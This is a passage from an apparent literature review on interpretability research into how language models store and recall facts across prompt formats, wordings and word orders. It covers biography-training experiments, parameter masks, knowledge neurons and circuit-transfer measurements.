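Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, had already found a large gap between learning a statement and answering a question about it. They trained small models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave six attributes in a fixed order, starting with the birth date. The models then learned to answer questions about half of the people. When asked the same questions about the other half, they averaged 9.7% accuracy. When the researchers mixed the biographies and questions from the start of training, average accuracy was 86.6%.

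To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to read the attributes from the model's hidden states at different points in a biography. The classifiers could identify the employer in only about 2% of cases until the word just before it, where accuracy rose to nearly 100%. The model had learned to recall the employer from all the preceding text, but a question supplies only the name and the relation.

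Varied training text solved most of the problem. With five biographies per person, each with different wording and sentence order, the classifiers could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the biography mentioned any of them. Accuracy on the questions rose to 96.6%, even though the model still learned the biographies before the questions. Subject enrichment therefore isn't automatic, since a model can memorize a fact word for word without making it available at the subject's name.

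Only some of the biographies had to be varied. When Allen-Zhu and Li added a second group of people with five varied biographies each, accuracy on the original group, with one biography per person, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. They call the added group celebrities because famous people are also described online in many ways. Much as in Jang and colleagues' first stage, what the model learned from some facts made others easier to retrieve.

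Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies start with the person's name, while questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" put the relation first. Their models still had nearly perfect recall despite the change of order. Jang and colleagues tested the opposite change, from a relation-first sentence to a subject-first prompt, which the causal mask could make harder. A model that learns from subject-first sentences has to form the subject's state before the relation appears, and this state could work for a prompt in either order. A model that learns from "The capital of X is Y." can use the word "capital" when it processes X, but a subject-first prompt doesn't provide that word in time. The comparison is only suggestive, because Allen-Zhu and Li's models were also trained on the questions for other people.

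In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) repeated the contrast by fine-tuning pretrained models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on the biographies of 10,000 invented people. In a shorter version presented at a Japanese conference in March 2026, Llama 3.2 3B answered 35.9% of the questions correctly when it learned the biographies first and 74.7% when training mixed the biographies and questions. Pythia answered 10.5% and 48.9% correctly. In the Llama model that learned the biographies first, accuracy fell from 78.9% for the birth date, the first attribute in each biography, to 16.4% for the employer, the fifth.

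In the conference paper, Zhang and colleagues trained a classifier to read a person's job from the hidden state after a question, then applied it to hidden states from statements. These included the full biography up to the job and short sentences such as "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". In the model trained in two stages, the results for the question and the full biography differed widely. Those for the question and the short sentence were within 10 percentage points, even though the short sentence puts the subject first and the question "What is the job of Meghan Charles?" puts the relation first. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the length of the text before the attribute, or the attribute's position in it, causes most of the mismatch.

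This model answered only 19.1% of the questions about jobs, so the small difference probably means that it did poorly on the short sentence too. It seems to need the rest of the biography. The longer paper supports this. With only the name and the relation, a classifier kept 47.8% of its full-text accuracy in the model trained in two stages, and 81.6% in the model with mixed training. Mixed training also made the hidden states for statements and questions more alike, and more of the model's parameters were used for both formats.

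### From invented facts to pretraining

Pythia-410M was trained on each invented capital about eleven times, always in the same sentence. Real capitals such as Paris appear in pretraining data in a great many wordings and in both word orders. Allen-Zhu and Li's results suggest that such variety makes a fact much easier to retrieve in a new format. Real capitals also don't show the same collapse, since GPT-2 Small recalls them in much the same way in either word order.

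Pretrained models have a milder form of the problem when they learn new facts. In *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on Wikipedia articles about films from 2023. The 7-billion-parameter model correctly answered 30.3% of questions about the films when it was trained on other questions after the articles, and 48.1% when those other questions came first. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the figures were 46.4% and 62.7%. As in Jang and colleagues' experiment, it helped to learn how people ask for facts before learning the facts. Jiang and colleagues think Llama 2 did better than Allen-Zhu and Li's models because its pretraining data already included many questions and answers.

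The gap also remains in much larger models. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) fine-tuned Google's Gemini 1.5 models on facts in several formats. Models that learned facts from questions and answers could also fill them in when they were missing from an encyclopedia article, but models that learned facts from articles did relatively poorly on direct questions. Both formats had about the same amount of text per fact, so the amount of information doesn't explain the gap.

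All these studies concern facts that a model learns late, and the evidence on facts from pretraining is less direct. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) tested 31 models on the capitals of real countries, using prompts that contained a false statement about the capital. Rephrasing the question alone could shift a model's reliance on its memory by up to 80 percentage points. But the wording might affect how far the model follows the false statement rather than whether it can retrieve the fact.

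*Knowing but Not Saying* (2026) looked at 300 trivia questions that a model answered correctly before fine-tuning but not afterwards. A prompt with four worked examples recovered the right answer in 90% of cases, so the fine-tuning had not erased these facts. However, 77.3% of the failures involved an answer in the wrong format or with too many words. The failures are therefore better evidence of how the model expressed its answers than of whether it could recall them.

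*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates storage from retrieval more clearly by examining facts that a model has stored but can't recall when asked directly. In models trained to reason at length, thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of these facts, compared with less than 20% of facts that the model hadn't stored, so a direct question can fail to retrieve a stored fact in these models too. But thinking changes much more than the last few words before the answer, so we can't tell whether the context state is responsible.

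Rare facts are probably the closest match to the invented capitals, because a model may have read them only a few times and in similar wording. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, found that how well a model has stored a fact affects how well it can use that fact later. In their simulations, a model could complete both common and rare facts in the original format, but it recalled rare facts less reliably in a new format. More pretraining narrowed some of these differences.

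The Pythia models' pretraining text is public, so researchers could search it for rare facts stated in only one word order. They could then test each fact with a subject-first and a relation-first prompt, keeping the final words as similar as possible. If the models recalled these facts mainly when the prompt matched the word order in the pretraining text, the possessive result would extend to pretraining.

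## Whether different formats use different parameters for the same fact

When a model recalls a fact in one format but not in another, it may have stored the fact once and be unable to reach it from some prompts, or it may have stored the fact separately for each format. Elhelo and colleagues looked for evidence in the order in which facts become available during training and in the parameters that each format needs.

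### Six formats and a prediction about training

They asked for each fact in six formats.

| Format | Example |
|---|---|
| Sentence completion | The capital city of France is |
| Fill-in-the-blank | The capital city of France is ___. |
| Open question | What is the capital city of France? |
| Multiple choice | The same question with four options |
| Negative multiple choice | What is NOT the capital city of France? (two options) |
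| Verification | True or false: The capital city of France is Paris. |

Completion, fill-in-the-blank and open questions are generation formats, because the model has to produce the answer, such as "Paris". The others are discrimination formats, because the model only has to pick or judge an answer.

Elhelo and colleagues tested 105 versions of OLMo-3-7B, an open model whose developers published snapshots from throughout its training. They used 230 facts about capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments, with ten wordings per format. They counted a fact as available in a format once the probability of the right answer, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, averaged more than 0.6 across the ten wordings. They counted the model as able to handle a format once at least 25% of the facts were available in it.

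If every format drew on the same store, a fact should be available in a format as soon as the model can handle that format and can already retrieve the fact in some other one:

E(f, t) ≤ max( E(f, any other format), E(t) )

Here E(f, t) is the first snapshot in which fact f is available in format t, and E(t) is the first in which the model can handle format t. For example, OLMo-3-7B could handle multiple choice from about step 99,000. If it could complete the sentence about France's capital at step 80,000, it should be able to pick Paris from four options by then.

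This prediction failed for 47.9% of the 1,031 combinations of fact and format that could test it, and for 50.3% in the larger OLMo-3.1-32B. With a stricter cutoff of 0.8, the failure rate changed little in the smaller model, to 49.2%, but fell to 33.5% in the larger one.

These failures are weaker evidence against the idea that each fact is stored once than they appear, because a model only has to meet a low bar to count as able to handle a format. Suppose a model has stored 100 facts once each and can already complete sentences about all of them. As it gradually gets better at multiple choice, 25 facts pass the cutoff first. The other 75 count as failures, although the model only needs more training on the format.

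A statistical test deals with part of this problem. Elhelo and colleagues modeled the log-probability of the right answer as the sum of one term for the fact and one for the format, which is what they would expect from a single store. The sum did not fit well, because 23% of the variance in the final 7B model came from interactions, meaning that particular facts were unusually easy or hard in particular formats. But a single store could also produce this pattern. The right answers for a well-learned fact and a poorly learned one may both have probabilities near 1 in an easy format but very different probabilities in a hard one, which the test would count as an interaction.

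Transfer also failed much more often in some directions than in others. Facts that the model could retrieve by completing a sentence became available in the other formats on time in 62–94% of cases. For facts that it could retrieve in either multiple-choice format, the rate was only 3–42%, excluding transfer to verification. Picking Paris from a list requires less knowledge than producing it, so a fact that the model can only pick from a list may simply be poorly learned.

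Facts also arrived late most often in sentence completion, where only 31.9% were on time. The cutoff may partly explain this, because "The capital city of France is" can continue with "located" or "a", and each of these continuations takes probability away from "Paris" even if the model has learned the answer.

### Searching for the components behind one answer

Elhelo and colleagues ran the parameter analysis on instruction-tuned OLMo-2 and Gemma-2 models with 7 to 27 billion parameters, using only facts that a model already recalled well in every format. They dropped sentence completion because it doesn't fit these models' chat layout, and added two-step questions, such as asking for the capital of the country that contains a given landmark.

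For each fact in each format, they trained a mask, a list of ones and zeros that marks every attention head and MLP neuron as kept or selected. Training minimized

L = L_nec + L_suff + L_spec + β · L_spar

where each term rewards one property of the selected components:

- Necessity (L_nec): setting the selected components to zero should reduce the probability of the answer to the level of guessing.
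- Sufficiency (L_suff): the researchers replace "France" with a placeholder such as "xx", so that the prompt no longer identifies the country. Restoring the selected components' activations from the intact prompt should bring "Paris" back.
- Specificity (L_spec): neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
- Sparsity (L_spar): the selection should be as small as possible, with β setting the weight of this goal.

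Each mask was trained on five wordings and tested on two others. For official languages in OLMo-2-7B, removing a format's components cut accuracy on the targeted fact and format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%. Restoring the components in the prompt with the placeholder recovered 69–102% of the lost accuracy. The other models and relations showed the same pattern, and in Gemma-2-27B accuracy on the targeted fact and format fell by 10–93%.

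### How cleanly the formats separate

An entanglement score summarizes how well a mask isolates its target:

entanglement = ⅓ · [ (1 − drop on the target) + change in other facts + change in other formats ]

If removing the components cuts accuracy by 80% on the target, 3% on other facts and 6% on other formats, the score is (0.20 + 0.03 + 0.06) / 3, or about 0.10. The 0.20 is the share of target accuracy that remains. Perfect isolation gives a score of zero. Averaged over three models and five relations, discrimination formats scored 0.21 and generation formats 0.11.

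Elhelo and colleagues conclude that discrimination formats share more of their components with other formats. But a third of the score measures how much accuracy remains on the target format after masking. A mask that cuts accuracy on its target by only 37% and affects nothing else would score 0.21, the same as the average for discrimination formats. Masking had its weakest effect on negative multiple choice, so that format's higher score may partly mean that the search found fewer of the components it needs. Among the discrimination formats, verification scored 0.25 and negative multiple choice 0.24, but ordinary multiple choice scored 0.15, close to fill-in-the-blank at 0.13 and open questions at 0.12.

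The same masks had different effects when the model reasoned step by step before answering (chain-of-thought). For facts about which country a landmark is in, removing a format's own components from Gemma-2-9B cut accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12–30% when it reasoned first. Elhelo and colleagues also removed, for each fact, the components of another format, choosing the one whose removal did the most damage. This cut accuracy by at most 8% for direct answers and by 11–31% for reasoned answers.

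They infer that reasoning draws on the components of several formats. This is plausible, because a model reasoning about an open question may well write "The capital of France is" along the way, in effect prompting itself in another format. A longer answer also gives any missing component more chances to cause an error, which could explain some of the extra damage.

### Whether the search creates the separation

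The training objective rewards the same separation that Elhelo and colleagues report. They also trained the masks for each fact one at a time and barred each mask from using components that an earlier one had selected, so the sets of components could not overlap.

The results were similar without this restriction. The overlap between two formats' neurons, measured as the number in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged 0.05, compared with 0.004 for randomly chosen neurons in the same layers. Two sets of 100 neurons with 10 in common would have an overlap of 10/190, or about 0.05. The sets are therefore mostly separate, but they share far more neurons than random sets do.

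Even without the ban, the specificity term still penalizes any component whose removal harms several formats, so the search would avoid a shared store for France's capital if the model had one. The masks can show that some components matter for one fact in one format, but they can't measure how much of the model's recall depends on components that the formats share. Testing on new wordings rules out masks that fit only the training prompts, but it doesn't remove this limitation.

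Redundant storage could also produce separable sets. In two multilingual models, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2023, *Journey to the Center of the Knowledge Neurons*) found pairs of neurons where suppressing either one barely affected the answer, but suppressing both substantially lowered its probability. The alternative computation paths that Hochman and colleagues found also suggest redundancy.

Copies of a fact can explain the masks if the formats use them to different degrees, but not if the copies are fully interchangeable, because removing one would then leave the answer intact. In this invented example, two components both store France's capital. Each number is what a component adds to the score of "Paris", and the model needs a total of at least 2 to answer correctly.

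| | Open question | Fill-in-the-blank |
|---|---|---|
| Component A | 3 | 1 |
| Component B | 1 | 3 |
| Total | 4 | 4 |
| After removing A | 1 | 3 |
| After removing B | 3 | 1 |

If component A is necessary and sufficient for the open question, and component B is necessary and sufficient for fill-in-the-blank, then after removing either one the model can still answer in the other format. The search would report two separate sets, even though both components hold the fact and contribute in both formats.

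Elhelo and colleagues say they don't know how many sets of components encode a given fact. They suggest repeating the search within one format while excluding the components already found. Another control would be to divide the wordings of a single format into two groups and train masks to separate them. If masks could separate "What is the capital of France?" from "Which city is France's capital?" as cleanly as they separate questions from fill-in-the-blank prompts, the separation would have little to do with format.

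### Fill-in-the-blank and open questions

Of the formats in the parameter analysis, fill-in-the-blank and open questions are closest to the cloze and question-answer formats. In Elhelo and colleagues' examples, both put the relation before the subject: "The capital city of France is ___" and "What is the capital city of France?" Comparing them therefore shows how statements differ from questions and doesn't test word order.

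Fill-in-the-blank also differs from a real cloze prompt because the model never continues the sentence directly. Both formats begin with an instruction and end with "Answer:". The shared ending is useful because it can't explain a difference between the two formats. But sentence completion, which is a real cloze prompt, has no masks.

Fill-in-the-blank prompts and open questions seem fairly close. Facts that the model could retrieve by filling in a blank reliably became available in open questions too. In Gemma-2-27B, restoring the fill-in-the-blank components for official languages also recovered 45% of the accuracy that open questions had lost, while no other restoration recovered more than 17% outside its own target. Yet removing components in this model never changed accuracy by more than 2% outside the target. The fill-in-the-blank components seem to carry information that helps with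 open questions, even though the model can answer those questions without them. This fits the invented example, in which each format uses a different copy of the fact, but the evidence comes from only 21 facts about one relation in one model.

### Knowledge neurons that change with the wording

Older research looked for individual neurons that store facts. In 2022, Dai and colleagues proposed that a fact depends on a handful of "knowledge neurons" in the MLP layers. Their method estimates how much each neuron raises the probability of the correct answer, by adding up gradients as the neuron's activation increases from zero to its actual value.

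If these neurons store the fact, the method should find roughly the same ones for every wording. Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, tested this on GPT-2, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B with ParaRel, a dataset of cloze prompts with several paraphrases for each relation. They calculated a consistency score for each fact:

consistency = neurons found for at least two wordings / neurons found for any wording

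Suppose the method finds neurons 1, 2 and 3 for one wording, 3, 4 and 5 for another, and 6, 7 and 8 for a third. Only neuron 3 appears more than once, so the score is 1/8, or 0.125. Chen and colleagues called a fact inconsistent if it scored below 0.1, so even this fact would count as consistent. With all three versions of the method they tried, 77% of the facts in Llama 3 8B still scored below 0.1, as did 55% in Llama 2 7B and 42% in GPT-2.

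They then tried to erase facts by zeroing the weights of the neurons found for one wording. For inconsistent facts in Llama 3 8B, the success score was 0.34 on that wording and 0.04 on the others. For consistent facts, the scores were 0.28 and 0.30. Erasing the neurons of all wordings together raised the score on other wordings to 0.40 for inconsistent facts, but also roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text.

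From this, Chen and colleagues conclude that for many facts the neurons are tied to the wording of the query rather than to the fact, which they call query localization. They also weakened attention to the positions that receive the most of it. This reduced the activation of the neurons found for the current wording but had little effect on those found for other wordings. In their account, attention selects which neurons express the fact. The experiment is compatible with the fact being stored separately for each wording, but also with a shared fact that different neurons help to express in different sentences.

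Even the consistent facts in Llama 3 8B scored below 0.2 on average, so the method rarely finds the same neurons for different wordings of a fact. Either the model uses different neurons for almost every wording, or individual neurons are a poor unit for locating facts.

Some of the dependence on wording found in earlier work probably came from studying neurons, which often respond to many unrelated facts. In *The Knowledge Microscope*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2025) instead used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into a larger number of more specialized features. They taught Gemma-2 models invented private details about people and then tried to erase them. The erasure score on rephrased questions was about 0.7 when they used features, compared with 0.25 when they used neurons. Using features also did less harm to unrelated facts, so the higher score doesn't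 come from damaging the model more.

The method of finding neurons has also drawn criticism. In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) applied it to grammar and found neurons for singular and plural as easily as others had found neurons for facts. Suppressing these neurons shifted the probabilities but changed the model's choice in at most 5.2% of cases. They conclude that MLP neurons store patterns of how words occur together, which don't amount to knowledge.

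*Darkness Visible* (2026) reports a small replication covering 20 prompts and one layer. Eight neurons ranked among the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts, although the answers were as different as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au". Removing each prompt's top 20 neurons raised the probability of the right answer by an average of 8 percentage points, which is hard to explain if those neurons store the answer. They appear to influence which kind of word comes next. If knowledge neurons generally do this, we would expect the ones identified for a fact to change with the wording, regardless of where the model stores that fact.

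### Separate storage or separate access

Elhelo and colleagues considered whether each format has its own mechanism for reading facts from a shared store. They argue that, if so, removing a format's reading mechanism should impair recall of every fact in that format, and removing a fact's store should impair recall of that fact in every format. Neither happened. Any remaining mechanism would have to be specific to both the fact and the format. They argue that such a mechanism already encodes which fact it retrieves, so the distinction between storing and reading no longer matters.

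The argument has two weaknesses. First, the specificity term keeps both general reading mechanisms and shared stores out of the masks, so their absence from the masks doesn't mean that the model lacks them. Second, a component can encode which fact is needed without storing the answer. Suppose the selected components only pass on that the subject is France, and MLPs shared by all formats then compute Paris. Restoring the selected components would bring back the answer because the rest of the model is still running, so they would pass the sufficiency test without storing the capital.

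Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, found individual neurons that seem to support recall about a particular subject across formats. They ran Qwen2.5-7B on fragments such as "The origin of Barack Obama" and "The role of Barack Obama" and looked for the neuron that responded most strongly and consistently at the subject's last token. For 99% of 200 well-known people, places and other subjects, this neuron was in layers 0 to 5. Reversing and amplifying the activation of Obama's neuron cut a normalized score for recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12 and left recall about Donald Trump almost unchanged. The effect was specific to the subject in 131 of the 200 cases.

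They then used the question-answer format and replaced the name with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?" They set the state at "X" to an average over many subjects and activated one subject's neuron there. Among questions the model could answer with the real name, the right answer appeared in its top five tokens 63.3% of the time, compared with 1.8% when they activated another subject's neuron. They tuned the activation strength separately for each subject, which may make the result look better than a fixed strength would.

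A neuron found with unfinished phrases can therefore also give access to facts that questions ask for, so the two formats share at least this early step in Qwen2.5-7B. The evidence is weaker for the other six models that Yona and colleagues tested. If OLMo and Gemma have similar neurons, the masks would leave them out, because removing one would harm recall of the same fact in every format.

Model editing also suggests that different wordings of a fact use some of the same parameters. An edit changes a model's weights so that it gives a new answer, for example Rome as the capital of Canada. According to Niu and colleagues, earlier evaluations found that about 90% of edits carry over to simple paraphrases, which can include changing "The capital of Canada is" to "Canada's capital is". When an edit carries over, both wordings must use the edited weights. This doesn't prove that they used the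 same parameters for the original fact, since a strong new association could override two separate old ones.

Large models also depend less on wording than query localization might suggest. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found no significant difference between questions that stayed close to the source text and more natural rephrasings in 104 comparisons across 13 models. These tests compared results over many facts, so they could miss differences on individual facts that cancel out. Reversed questions, which ask for the subject instead of the attribute, were harder. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% in reverse. With multiple-choice options, however, reversed questions were no harder for any of the 13 models. The models could recognize an answer that they failed to produce, which is easier to explain if the fact is stored but hard to access than if it is missing.

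Activation patching could separate storage from access more directly. One could disable the components that a mask selects for "What is the capital city of France?", so that the model fails, and then insert the state at "France" from "The official language of France is ___". If the model then answered "Paris", the disabled components could not be the only place where it stores the capital, and they probably helped identify the country. If it still failed, those components might store the capital or help the model use the word "capital". Distinguishing these two possibilities would require further patches at later positions.

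## Whether a circuit found on one wording holds on another

The masks that Elhelo and colleagues trained separate the formats partly because the training objective rewards separation. Circuit discovery does not reward separation. Researchers find a circuit using prompts in one wording and can then test it on another. If the circuit for "France's capital is" also reproduces the model's behavior on "The capital of France is", the two formats must have much in common. Most studies of this kind use grammar, arithmetic or other tasks, and there is little evidence on factual recall.

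### From scored connections to a circuit

Automatic methods treat the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and each edge carries the output of one component to a later one. GPT-2 Small has 32,491 edges and Llama 3.1 8B has about a million.

To score the edges, researchers pair each prompt with a corrupted version of the same length that has a different answer, such as "The capital of France is" with "The capital of Japan is". They also choose a measure m of the model's behavior, for example the score of "Paris" minus the score of "Tokyo". An edge is important if m changes a lot when that edge carries its activation from the Japan prompt while the rest of the model processes the France prompt. Testing every edge this way takes one run per edge, so a faster method called edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the change from a gradient:

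s(e; x) ≈ (a_Japan − a_France) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the activation that edge e carries, and the gradient ∂m/∂a says how quickly m changes with it. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, point out that the usual procedure then averages each edge's score over all n prompts in the dataset:

s_D(e) = (1/n) · Σ s(e; x_i)

The edges with the highest averages form the circuit. Researchers keep either a fixed share, such as the top 5%, or the smallest set that reproduces the model's behavior well enough.

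Averaging can hide a difference between formats. Suppose one edge scores 0.8 on every subject-first prompt and 0 on every relation-first prompt, while another scores 0.4 on every prompt. In a dataset with equal numbers of each format, both edges average 0.4, and the procedure treats them as equally important parts of a single circuit.

The scores also contain errors. A gradient at one point can be misleading, so a widely used variant, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several steps between the corrupted prompt and the intact one. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, argue that this average weights the steps wrongly, because an activation may change a lot in one step and hardly at all in the next. In an invented example, an activation rises from 0 to 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is 2, and from 0.9 to 1.0 in the second, where the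 gradient is 0. EAP-IG multiplies the total change by the average gradient, which gives 1.0 × 1 = 1.0. Wu and colleagues' method weights each gradient by the change in its own step, which gives 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8. Across several samples of 1,000 prompts from the same dataset, its circuits agreed with each other at least as well as those from EAP-IG, and often better. Some of the disagreement between circuits therefore comes from the scoring method rather than the model.

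### Faithfulness, transfer and overlap

To measure faithfulness, researchers run the model on the intact prompt but give every edge outside the circuit its activation from the corrupted prompt. They then calculate

f = (m(C) − m(empty)) / (m(G) − m(empty))

where m(G) is the result for the full model, m(C) the result when only the circuit C processes the intact prompt, and m(empty) the result when no edge does. If the full model prefers "Paris" to "Tokyo" by 4 points, the empty circuit prefers "Tokyo" by 4, and the circuit prefers "Paris" by 3.2, faithfulness is (3.2 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.90. The value can exceed 1 if the circuit favors the right answer more strongly than the full model does, and it can fall below 0 if the circuit does worse than no circuit at all.

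To compare two formats i and j, Rai and colleagues test both circuits on prompts in format j and take the difference, the transfer gap:

gap(i → j) = f(C_j, D_j) − f(C_i, D_j)

C_i is the circuit found on format i, C_j is the circuit found on format j, and D_j is a set of test prompts in format j that were not used to find either circuit. Both circuits are tested on the same prompts, so a format that is harder for every circuit does not by itself produce a gap between them.

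The following faithfulness values are invented. Each row is a circuit, and each column is the format of the test prompts.

| Circuit found on | Subject-first | Relation-first | Question-answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-first | 0.90 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| Relation-first | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Question-answer | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

Suppose gaps of up to 0.06 could be due to chance. Then the subject-first circuit transfers to relation-first prompts, with a gap of 0.88 − 0.86 = 0.02, but the relation-first circuit does not transfer to subject-first prompts, where its gap is 0.90 − 0.55 = 0.35. The question-answer circuit transfers to relation-first prompts, with a gap of 0.05, but the relation-first circuit does not transfer to question-answer prompts, where its gap is 0.28. Transfer between the subject-first and question-answer formats fails in both directions, with gaps of 0.25 and 0.40.

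These numbers would fit a model in which all three formats share a core set of components that is enough for relation-first prompts, while each of the other two formats needs additional components. Neither an average of the whole table nor a test in only one direction would show this pattern.

Transfer compares what two circuits can do, whereas edge overlap compares which edges they contain. Edge overlap is the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in at least one of them. This is the Jaccard index, which Elhelo and colleagues applied to neurons. It is easy to misread, because two equally large circuits that share 73% of their edges have an overlap of only about 0.58.

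### Making the formats comparable

Some methods treat the same connection at different token positions as separate edges. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues, 2026), a study of how language models grade texts, uses one of these methods. Comparing the three France prompts with such a method would be meaningless if positions were numbered from left to right. An edge from position 1 to position 4 connects "France" to "is" in the subject-first prompt, "The" to "France" in the relation-first prompt, and "Q" to "is" in the question-answer prompt. Researchers have to match positions by role instead, such as the last subject position, the relation word and the final position.

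Some edges in one wording's circuit cannot exist in another's. In "France's capital is", attention can carry information from the subject to the relation word. In "The capital of France is", the causal mask allows it to carry information only from the relation word to the subject. Word order alone could therefore keep the overlap between the complete circuits for these two formats below 1, so a fair comparison would report the overlap separately for edges that are possible in both.

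Ignoring position removes this problem, but the comparison then can't show where components recall the fact. Rai and colleagues count an edge between two components as the same wherever it operates, and Feldhus and colleagues also drop positions when they calculate overlap. A head that reads "France" from the word "capital" in one prompt and from "is" in another would count as shared. That is the right choice when the question is only which components recall the fact.

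Accuracy matters because faithfulness is a ratio. Suppose that m(empty) is zero in two formats, and the full model's margin for the right answer is 4.0 points in one and 0.5 in the other. A circuit that falls 0.4 points short of the full model in both has a faithfulness of 0.90 in the first format and 0.20 in the second. Rai and colleagues therefore warn readers to compare drops in faithfulness with the model's accuracy on each variant. Wu and colleagues found an extreme case among individual prompts, where the faithfulness of a 31-edge circuit differed from the ideal value of 1 by 0.27 and that of a larger circuit differed by about 80. Such large values mostly came from prompts on which the full model's margin changed very little, which made the denominator tiny.

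For factual recall, accuracy also provides information that m does not. A model may strongly prefer "Paris" to "Tokyo" after "France's capital is" and still continue with "located". Testing all formats only on facts that the model answers correctly in every format would avoid this problem, but it would favor well-known facts.

Finally, two circuits for the same format will differ if they come from different samples of prompts. Rai and colleagues found an overlap of 0.580 between circuits from separate halves of one variant's data, compared with 0.026 for random sets containing 5% of the edges. An overlap of 0.55 between two formats would therefore be close to the overlap within one format. But some of their pairs of different variants overlapped by more than 0.75, so each comparison needs its own baseline.

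### Variants of one task

Rai and colleagues tested transfer on four tasks, none of which is factual recall:

- In indirect object identification, the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary".
- In entity binding, it reads which object is in which box and then names the contents of one box.
- In arithmetic, it adds numbers.
- In sequence completion, it continues a repeated series of names.

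Three of these tasks include all the information needed in the prompt, and the fourth requires a calculation. The researchers created 32 variants of the tasks by changing the wording, the difficulty or the kind of names and labels. They used GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. For each variant, they found a circuit with EAP-IG on 600 prompts, kept the top 5% of edges, and tested the circuit on 200 other prompts.

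To decide which gaps were too large to be due to chance, they repeatedly resampled the test prompts and measured how much a circuit's faithfulness on its own variant changed. The resulting threshold was typically about 0.06. A transfer failed if its gap exceeded the higher of the two variants' thresholds.

| Task | Transfers both ways | One way | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification | 3 | 14 | 4 |
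| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Arithmetic | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All 136 pairs | 43 | 86 | 7 |

One-way transfer was by far the most common result, so a study that tested only one direction could easily reach the wrong conclusion. However, the totals mainly describe entity binding, which supplied 101 of the 136 pairs. Many of those pairs reuse the same few variants, so they are not independent.

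The failed transfers also vary widely in severity. In GPT-2 Small, the circuit found on prompts with "Mary" and "John" scored 0.56 on prompts with "Person X" and "Person Y", while the circuit found on those lettered prompts scored 0.83. The lettered prompts also end in "Person" instead of "to", so the change in the final word may partly explain this failure. In Llama, one transfer counted as a failure even though its faithfulness was 0.91 instead of 0.98.

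The thresholds don't account for chance variation in the prompts used to find a circuit, because Rai and colleagues resampled only the prompts used to test it. A circuit may transfer badly because the prompts used to find it happened not to reveal some useful edges. Finding several circuits per variant, each from a new sample of prompts, would show how often this happens.

One comparison changes only the order of two names. The sentence begins either "When Mary and John went to the store" or "When John and Mary went to the store", and "Mary" is the answer both times. The table shows the faithfulness of the circuit found on each order when tested on both orders.

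| Model | Mary first: same order | Mary first: other order | John first: same order | John first: other order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.85 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 0.85 |

In GPT-2 Small and Llama, the circuit found on John-first prompts works about as well as the Mary-first circuit or better on Mary-first prompts, but the Mary-first circuit does worse than the John-first circuit on John-first prompts. In Qwen, the order hardly matters. Accuracy doesn't explain the difference in GPT-2 Small, which answers at least 98.8% of the prompts correctly in both orders. Rai and colleagues found the same one-way pattern when they tested each edge directly instead of estimating its effect with EAP-IG. The estimates might have missed something, since GPT-2 Small's Mary-first circuit is weak even on Mary-first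 prompts. In the direct test, the Mary-first circuit scored 0.87 on Mary-first prompts and 0.54 on John-first prompts, where the John-first circuit scored 0.94.

Word order can therefore affect which circuit researchers find, even when it does not affect accuracy, and the effect depends on the model. Reversing subject and relation is a bigger change than swapping two names, because it also changes what information the model has when processing the subject.

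The arithmetic prompts include both bare expressions, such as "10 + 50 =", and questions, such as "What is the addition of 20 and 40? Answer:". In Llama, the circuits found on these two formats had an overlap of only 0.35, meaning they shared about half their edges. Yet the expression circuit scored 1.00 on the questions, compared with 0.97 for the questions' own circuit. The question circuit scored 0.90 on the expressions, compared with 0.93 for the expressions' own circuit. Circuits found on a question and on an unfinished statement can therefore contain rather different edges and still explain both formats almost equally well.

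### One faithful circuit, two mechanisms

Rai and colleagues also mixed prompts from two tasks and looked for a single circuit. In Llama, the arithmetic circuit scored −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scored 0.12 on arithmetic, so neither explained the other task. A circuit found on an equal mixture scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as high as each task's own circuit.

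The mixed circuit was largely a combination of the other two. Of its edges, 28% were in both single-task circuits, 15% only in the arithmetic circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. Each of the three circuits contained 5% of the model's edges. In Llama that is roughly 50,000 edges, which is apparently enough for two mechanisms.

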